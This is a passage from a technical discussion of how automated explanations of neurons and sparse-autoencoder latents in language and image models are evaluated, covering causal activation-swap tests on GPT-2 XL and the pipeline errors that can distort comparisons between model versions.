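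The ranking of the methods is less certain than the main results suggest. SigLIP helped produce the explanations from the top-ranked method, Linear Explanations, and also supplied the prior probabilities used in those results, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent of the explanations. When the researchers used the same prior for every image instead, Linear Explanations still scored low, averaging 0.13 on one model and 0.10 on the other, and its lead over the next-best method was no longer statistically significant.

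Human ratings can confirm that an input contains what the explanation describes, if ordinary raters recognise the concept. A latent that responds to a type of mathematical proof would need expert raters. Human ratings may also add little to automatic labels. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that labels from SigLIP alone gave errors only about 15% larger than the human study's. These results come from image models, and checking a passage of text takes longer than checking an image.

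### Explanations that are right about activity and wrong about effects

The tests described so far cannot show what the rest of the model does with a unit. A neuron may respond reliably to years while later layers get the year from somewhere else. Huang and colleagues ran a second test to check whether GPT-2 XL used its neurons in ways that matched their explanations.

In one example, the model should complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Researchers run the model on this prompt but give a neuron the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year to the output, the answer should change to 2001. The new value comes from a real prompt, so the neuron stays within its normal range. Amplifying the neuron many times over could push it outside that range.

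The tasks depended on numbers, verbs, time expressions or places, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so they swapped groups. They ranked neurons by how strongly OpenAI's explanations and scores linked them to the concept, swapped the top few per cent, and counted how often the model gave the expected answer. They did the same with random neurons and with neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely on the test inputs.

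Neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random neurons on most tasks. On numbers, they had more effect than random neurons but much less than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, so influential neurons existed, but the explanations didn't identify them.

That comparison favours the neurons chosen by activation, because the researchers picked them using the same inputs they tested them on. But this advantage does not explain why the explanations did no better than chance. The researchers also merged many explanations into broad concepts, counting "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" as "numbers", so the test provides little evidence about any one explanation. OpenAI had only tried to describe what activates each neuron. The result is therefore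 mainly a reason not to use such explanations to decide which neurons to edit.

Later researchers have mostly accepted this criticism. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* cites Huang and colleagues' result as a reason to describe and score a unit's effects separately from what activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues limit their recommendations to explanations of what activates a unit. Liu and colleagues found that most latents they examined respond to one thing and promote another, which suggests that a single description would often be wrong about one of the two.

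Huang and colleagues treat one successful activation edit as strong evidence for an explanation and each failure as a reason for somewhat less confidence. If an edit changes the answer as the explanation predicts, the model can use that unit for that task. If nothing changes, the explanation may be wrong, other units may also carry the same information, or the task may not depend on the concept as the researcher assumed. An edit also cannot confirm what activates a unit. A neuron that makes "2001" more likely when edited may normally respond to something other than years.

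### Errors that differ between two versions

If the pipeline's error is larger for one version of a model than for the other, the difference looks like an effect of the intervention, even when both versions go through the same pipeline. Paulo and Belrose make the general point that it is hard to separate how interpretable latents are from how well the pipeline explains and scores them, and an intervention can change either.

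Preparing the input text inconsistently can also cause such an error. Many models expect a special token at the start of every text. When Chen recomputed SAE activations for GPT-2 small without this token, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was only 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the token was present. Without it, the first real word typically accounted for 84% of the latents' total activation. If a pipeline added the token for a fine-tuned model but not for the original, nearly every latent would appear to have changed.

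An intervention can also change clues in the test items. Suppose a fuzzing scorer would reach 0.80 from the explanations alone, but reaches 0.85 because active and inactive passages have different numbers of marks. An intervention that removes weak activations makes these numbers more similar, because the pipeline no longer counts weakly active tokens when it marks inactive passages. The score may then fall to 0.80, which would make the units seem harder to explain even though only the clue has disappeared.

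A simulation score can rise because more of the variation in a unit's activity falls between passages. Suppose $r_w$ is 0.3 and $r_b$ is 0.6 for both the original and the altered model, so the scorer is no better at finding the right tokens or the right passages in one model than in the other. In the original model, $B$ and $\hat B$ are both 0.04, and the score is 0.31. If the altered model's units stay active throughout some passages and silent in others, both values might rise to 0.36, which would raise the score to 0.41. Reporting $r_w$ and $r_b$ separately would show that neither had improved.

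Human ratings have a different weakness, because raters' errors do more harm when concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron fires exactly when a concept is present, and the concept appears in 10% of images before an intervention and 1% after it. With the 23% error rate, the correlation between the neuron's firing and one rater's labels would fall from 0.36 to 0.13, even though the explanation is perfect both times.

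Errors can also hide a real change. Suppose a neuron fires on every day of the week, and after fine-tuning it fires only on "Wednesday". If the explainer still writes "days of the week", a test that uses the neuron's top-activating passages and a few random ones will probably give the same high score as before. The top passages all contain "Wednesday", and the random ones seldom mention any day. Researchers could catch this by writing sentences about all seven days and running them through both versions of the model.
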